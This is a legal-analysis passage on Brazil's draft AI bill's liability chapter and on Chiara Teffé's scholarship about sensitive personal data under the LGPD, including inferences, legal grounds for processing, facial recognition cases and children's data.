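Congress has been considering a general AI bill, 2338/2023, which includes a chapter on liability. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024) and sent it to the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Câmara's president, Hugo Motta, said that the text was still in preparation and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Câmara was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

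Under article 35 of the text that Mulholland quotes, the Consumer Code continues to govern harm in consumer relationships. Under article 36, the Civil Code and special legislation continue to govern other harm caused by systems that AI businesses operate or use. To decide which kind of liability applies, a court must consider how autonomous and how risky the system is, who the parties are, and whether another statute already has a liability rule for them. Article 38 keeps participants in regulatory test environments liable for damage, and article 39 preserves liability rules in special laws.

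Teffé and Medon proposed a similar approach in 2020, with the Consumer Code applying to consumers and liability in other cases decided case by case, depending on the parties and the system's autonomy. The similarity is not evidence that they influenced the bill, since Tepedino and others held similar views. The bill would probably also leave directors under the fault-based rules of company law. In describing the liability chapter, Mulholland mentions neither compulsory insurance nor a rule on development risk, so these two ideas from Teffé's 2017 text would remain open.

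The commission of jurists that prepared the original draft had proposed clearer rules. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, in proportion to their part in the damage. For other systems, the law would have presumed fault unless the business proved it had been careful. Mulholland prefers that version because it gave companies a reason to assess and document risks in advance. She thinks the change serves economic interests opposed to stricter liability, but she infers this from the text and offers no evidence of who pressed for it.

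Under article 37 of the bill, the judge "shall" reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome. Mulholland welcomes this but objects that the bill doesn't define how difficult proof must be for the burden to be reversed. For the dairy in the example, the reversal could matter more than the choice between fault-based and strict liability, because the dairy has never seen the vetting system. If the judge reversed the burden, the supermarket would have to show that it had chosen and supervised the system with care.

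## Sensitive personal data and facial recognition

Teffé's longest work, *Dados pessoais sensíveis* (2022), is about the data that AI systems and online services use. She defended it as her doctoral thesis before a board that included Tepedino, Souza, Branco and Mulholland, and Editora Foco published it as a book under the same title that year. Both versions have four chapters, which cover the purpose of the category of sensitive data, the kinds of data that belong to it, the legal grounds for using them, and security.

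### What makes data sensitive

Article 5 of the LGPD lists the types of sensitive data, which are racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, membership of a union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation, health, sex life, and genetic and biometric data. The statute doesn't explain what these have in common.

Teffé looks for the answer in the purpose of the list, which is what she means by a "functional" analysis. She finds that the list is meant to prevent unlawful or abusive discrimination and to let people develop their personalities and choose how to live without interference. The category therefore protects more than secrets. A union member may be open about belonging and still need protection from an employer who screens out union members.

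On this account, the sensitivity of data depends partly on how someone uses it. For example, a pharmacy might record that a customer buys insulin every month. Purchase records are not on the list in article 5, but this one suggests that the customer or a relative has diabetes. The customer has little to fear if the pharmacy uses the record only to restock its shelves, but may face a higher premium if the pharmacy passes it to a health insurer.

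Teffé proposes eight factors for such cases. They include the nature of the data, the purpose and conditions of their use, the interests of whoever holds or may receive them, and the other information available about the person or their group. They also include what technology can do with the data now or later, how the result could affect the person's life, and whether it could stigmatise them or expose them to discrimination. She doesn't say how much weight each factor has, so two careful lawyers could apply all eight to the pharmacy and reach different conclusions.

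The hardest factor is intention. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, whom Teffé quotes, discuss a pizzeria that delivers to a drug-abuse centre. On one view, its delivery records become health data only if the pizzeria intends to use them to infer something about its customers' health. Teffé thinks intention can't be the only test, because a company can deny it, and a careless company may let outsiders make the inference. She also warns against ignoring intention, because a company might collect harmless-looking data in the hope that future software will extract diagnoses from them.

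Article 11, paragraph 1 of the LGPD covers inferences by applying the stricter rules to any processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person, subject to special legislation. The insurer that uses the insulin purchases to identify diabetics is therefore handling sensitive data, even though the pharmacy recorded only a product and a price. The data protection authority, the ANPD, took a similar approach in a 2021 guide for election campaigns. A campaign's list of donors and volunteers may contain only names and contact details, but its connection to a candidate can reveal the political opinions of the people on it.

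Names alone can have this effect. Teffé cites a 2018 press report that British insurers quoted higher car premiums to drivers called Mohammed than to drivers called John. She also cites a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, who predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation, ethnicity and political views from their "likes".

These examples make the stricter rules attractive, but they also create a problem for her theory. Teffé concedes that it is now hard to think of any personal data that are not potentially sensitive. If nearly all data qualify, the special category loses its purpose, and she warns against stretching it too far. In the thesis, she responds by proposing a further category of "highly sensitive" data with stronger safeguards. It would cover certain health, genetic and biometric information, and certain sensitive data about especially vulnerable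 people, such as children, some older people and people with disabilities. The title of the corresponding section in the book refers instead to the sensitive data of "hypervulnerable" people and to high-risk contexts.

### The grounds for using sensitive data

Anyone who processes personal data in Brazil needs a legal ground. Article 7 lists the grounds for ordinary data and article 11 those for sensitive data. Both lists include legal obligations, public policy, research, protecting someone's life or physical safety, and health care. The main differences are these:

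| Ground | Ordinary data | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Free, informed and unambiguous, for a stated purpose | Also specific and highlighted |
| Contract | Available for performing a contract | Available only for the regular exercise of rights, including rights under a contract |
| Legitimate interests | Available after weighing them against the person's rights | Not available |
| Protection of credit | Available | Not available |
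| Preventing fraud | Often falls under legitimate interests | A separate ground, limited to identifying and authenticating people in electronic systems |

The loss of "legitimate interests" matters most to businesses. Under this flexible ground, a shop can email past customers about products they may like without asking each of them first. Teffé and Viola write in their study of legal grounds that the business must have a specific interest and weigh it against what customers would reasonably expect. More invasive or surprising uses are harder to justify.

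In an example from the thesis, set during the pandemic, a company measured its employees' temperatures at the entrance each day and kept the results in a spreadsheet with their names. Because health data are sensitive, the company could not rely on its legitimate interest in a safe office. It could point to the protection of life and physical safety, but that would hardly justify keeping the spreadsheet, since a temperature reading soon stops being useful.

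Article 11 lists consent in one clause and the other grounds for processing sensitive data in a second, which applies only where the processing is "indispensable". Some scholars conclude that consent has priority. Mulholland disagrees and treats all the grounds as equal. Teffé reports both views and advises choosing the most suitable and secure ground for each case.

Teffé sets strict standards for consent when a company relies on it. In their 2020 article on consent, Tepedino and Teffé hold that a company must interpret a person's consent narrowly and can't extend it to another purpose, a later period or recipients it didn't mention. In the thesis, Teffé adds that silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent, and that people should be able to accept one use of their data and refuse another. If a customer withdraws consent, the company can't continue using the data on a different legal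 ground that it had kept in reserve.

But Teffé doesn't think better consent forms solve the problem. People who face dozens of requests a day stop reading them, and a designer can make the "accept" button much easier to find than the "refuse" button. An employee who fears dismissal is unlikely to refuse. Teffé therefore advises employers to avoid relying on consent, especially for sensitive data, and cites a €150,000 fine that the Greek authority imposed on PwC for wrongly relying on its own staff's consent. She allows exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to shoot in an office. Employees can freely agree to appear if those who refuse can sit at an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffer no penalty.

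Teffé's safeguards apply whatever the legal ground for processing the data. An organisation should collect as little as it can, record where the data go, encrypt them, and delete them when it no longer needs them. A gym that lets members in by fingerprint should erase a member's print when their membership ends. Teffé also recommends an impact report, a written assessment of the risks and the measures against them, for large collections of sensitive data and for sensitive data about minors. The LGPD doesn't generally require one for sensitive data, though the ANPD can ask for it.

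### Is the list closed?

Lawyers disagree about whether article 5 lists every kind of sensitive data or only gives examples. Teffé holds that it gives examples. She reasons that data protection is a personality right, and that Brazilian law doesn't limit personality rights to those listed in statutes, because people need protection against threats that legislators didn't foresee. She adds that the list isn't described as exhaustive in the LGPD, and that article 11 extends the stricter rules to data that reveal something sensitive. In some contexts she would add social origin, finances and criminal records. The 2011 law on credit histories already treats social origin as sensitive.

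Marcel Leonardi takes the opposite view. He argues that the law should normally define sensitive data exhaustively because it restricts their use so heavily. A hospital or bank with millions of records can't apply an eight-factor test to every postcode, so it has to know in advance which rules apply to each field in its database.

Felipe Palhares, Luis Prado and Paulo Vidigal probably give the best answer to Teffé. They hold that location data, photographs and shopping habits are not sensitive in themselves, but that the inferences drawn from them are, and that article 11 already covers those inferences. On this reading, the paragraph that Teffé cites for an open list is evidence for a closed one. If judges could add to article 5 whenever data threatened to cause discrimination, Congress would have had less need for a separate rule, with its own condition about harm, on data that reveal sensitive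 facts.

The dispute makes no difference for the insulin purchases, since both sides would apply the stricter rules to the insurer. It matters for data that can hurt people without revealing anything on the list. The clearest case is a criminal conviction, which doesn't reveal a person's health, religion or sex life but can keep them out of work long after their sentence ends. To keep a file of convictions, an employer would need one of the grounds in article 11 if the list is open, but could argue that it had a legitimate interest if the list is closed.

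Even then, the LGPD would forbid the employer from processing any personal data for unlawful or abusive discrimination. In 2017 Brazil's highest labour court also held that employers may demand criminal-record certificates only where a statute, the nature of the job or a special degree of trust justifies it, as with carers and long-distance lorry drivers. These rules weaken the claim that a closed list would leave people unprotected, but they don't refute it, because a ban on discrimination is hard to enforce when rejected candidates never learn the reason.

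Reading the list of sensitive data as closed fits the text better, and the need for certainty is a serious reason to read it that way. Teffé's strongest point is about criminal records, which have a special article in the European regulation that inspired Brazil's LGPD but not in the LGPD itself. Congress could fill this gap by adding criminal records to the list, which would give companies clearer notice than a judgment after the event.

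José Luiz de Moura Faleiros Júnior, a scholar of digital law, reviewed the book favourably in *Resenha à obra Dados pessoais sensíveis* (2023). He reports Teffé's view that the list is illustrative and raises no objection, but he doesn't discuss the arguments for a closed list. He regards the legal grounds in articles 7 and 11 as exhaustive, because both articles allow processing "only" in the cases they name. The two positions are compatible, because courts could recognise new kinds of sensitive data without inventing new legal grounds for using them. His agreement is modest evidence for her view, since in the thesis she thanks a José Faleiros, probably the same person, for academic discussions.

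Faleiros Júnior also cites Statement 690, which a conference of civil-law jurists approved in May 2022. It extends the stronger protection to the "sensitive processing" of personal data and refers to article 11, paragraph 1. Such statements guide judges but do not bind them. Statement 690 supports Teffé's position on inferences, but it is also compatible with the view that the list of sensitive data is closed.

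A ruling by the STJ in March 2023 points towards the closed reading. In AREsp 2.130.619, an electricity customer sought compensation after her data leaked, and the court held that the leak alone did not entitle her to it. The leaked details were ordinary identifying data, and the court reasoned that article 5 expressly states which data are sensitive. It did not have to decide how to treat a file that revealed an illness or a conviction.

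### Facial recognition

The LGPD's list of sensitive data includes biometric data, so the dispute about the list's limits matters less here. The law doesn't define biometric data, however, and Teffé looks to European law, under which the data must result from specific technical processing and allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. An ordinary photograph therefore doesn't qualify, though the right to one's image still protects the person in it. The photograph becomes biometric data when software turns the face into a template that it can match against others.

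People also cannot replace a face or fingerprint after a leak the way they can replace a password. Teffé wants organisations to try less invasive methods first.

Teffé wrote about facial recognition before finishing her thesis. In 2020 she and Elora Fernandes published a chapter on the protection and limits of sensitive data in facial recognition, and a column on whether the technology should be free, regulated or banned. In 2021 she published an article with Eleonora Ceia on policing in Rio. In the thesis, she judges the technology by how it is used, which amounts to supporting strict regulation without a general ban.

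To show when consent to facial recognition is valid, she uses the British data protection authority's example of a gym that admits members by scanning their faces. If the scan is the only way in, their consent is invalid because they can't refuse it and still use the gym. Members can validly consent to the scan if the gym also offers a card or a password.

The second is a real case from the São Paulo metro. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4, installed platform doors with advertising screens and cameras. The system estimated passengers' sex, age group and emotional reaction to the advertisements, to help the company sell advertising more effectively. The consumer institute Idec and other organisations sued for at least R$100 million. In May 2021 a trial judge banned the practice unless passengers gave prior, informed consent, and ordered the company to pay R$100,000 for collective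 harm.

Teffé welcomes the judgment but objects that consent was the wrong remedy. Many passengers have no other way to travel, so few could freely refuse. She also doubts that the purpose was legitimate, since it was purely commercial and served no significant public interest. Her objection follows from her general view of consent and is more protective than the ruling, which allowed the company to start again if it gave notice and obtained consent in a suitable way.

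The case also shows a difficulty with the European definition of biometric data, which may not cover a camera's estimate of a passenger's gender, age and mood if no template is created that could identify the passenger. The judge nevertheless relied on the protection of sensitive data, along with image rights and consumer law. Teffé's approach could explain that result, because she considers how the company uses a face and what that use could lead to. Under a strict reading of the list, image rights and consumer law would be more important.

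Police use of facial recognition is harder to control, because article 4 of the LGPD excludes processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation. The article calls for a special statute to govern this processing, with proportionate and strictly necessary measures, due process and respect for the LGPD's general principles. A private company may take part only under the supervision of a public body, which must inform the ANPD, and may not process an entire security database unless the company is wholly state-owned.

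Teffé's example is the 2019 Carnival in Rio, when the military police tested facial recognition with the telephone company Oi and technology from Huawei. The police made some arrests, and critics objected to the lack of transparency and questioned whether the system worked. She asks how far the security exclusion applies to such a partnership, and whether the state could stretch "public security" to cover almost anything in the public interest. The LGPD doesn't settle either question. In November 2020, a commission of jurists presented a draft of the special statute, which covered policing and criminal prosecution but not defence. It was still a draft when she completed the thesis. The AI bill, 2338/2023, would restrict real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for the police.

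### Children's data

Article 14 of the LGPD requires anyone who processes the data of children and adolescents to act in their best interests. For children, defined in Brazilian law as under 12, it also requires the specific and highlighted consent of a parent or guardian. A strict reading could prevent a school or hospital from using a child's data without this consent, even where it would not need consent to use an adult's.

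Teffé rejects that reading and regards parental consent as one ground among several. She would also accept the grounds in articles 7 and 11, though she has reservations about legitimate interests and the protection of credit. She argues that the child's best interests must come first whatever the ground, and considers an impact report essential. Because the paragraph on parental consent doesn't mention adolescents, she tentatively concludes that they can consent for themselves to the use of their data. In May 2023 the ANPD also accepted the grounds in articles 7 and 11 for children and adolescents, provided that the minor's best interests prevail. It did not share her reservation about legitimate interests.

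Law 15.211, which Brazil adopted in September 2025, adds duties for online services that minors are likely to use. Social networks must link the accounts of users under 16 to a guardian's account. The law also forbids companies to profile children and adolescents, or analyse their emotions, to target advertising at them, regardless of whose consent the companies have obtained.
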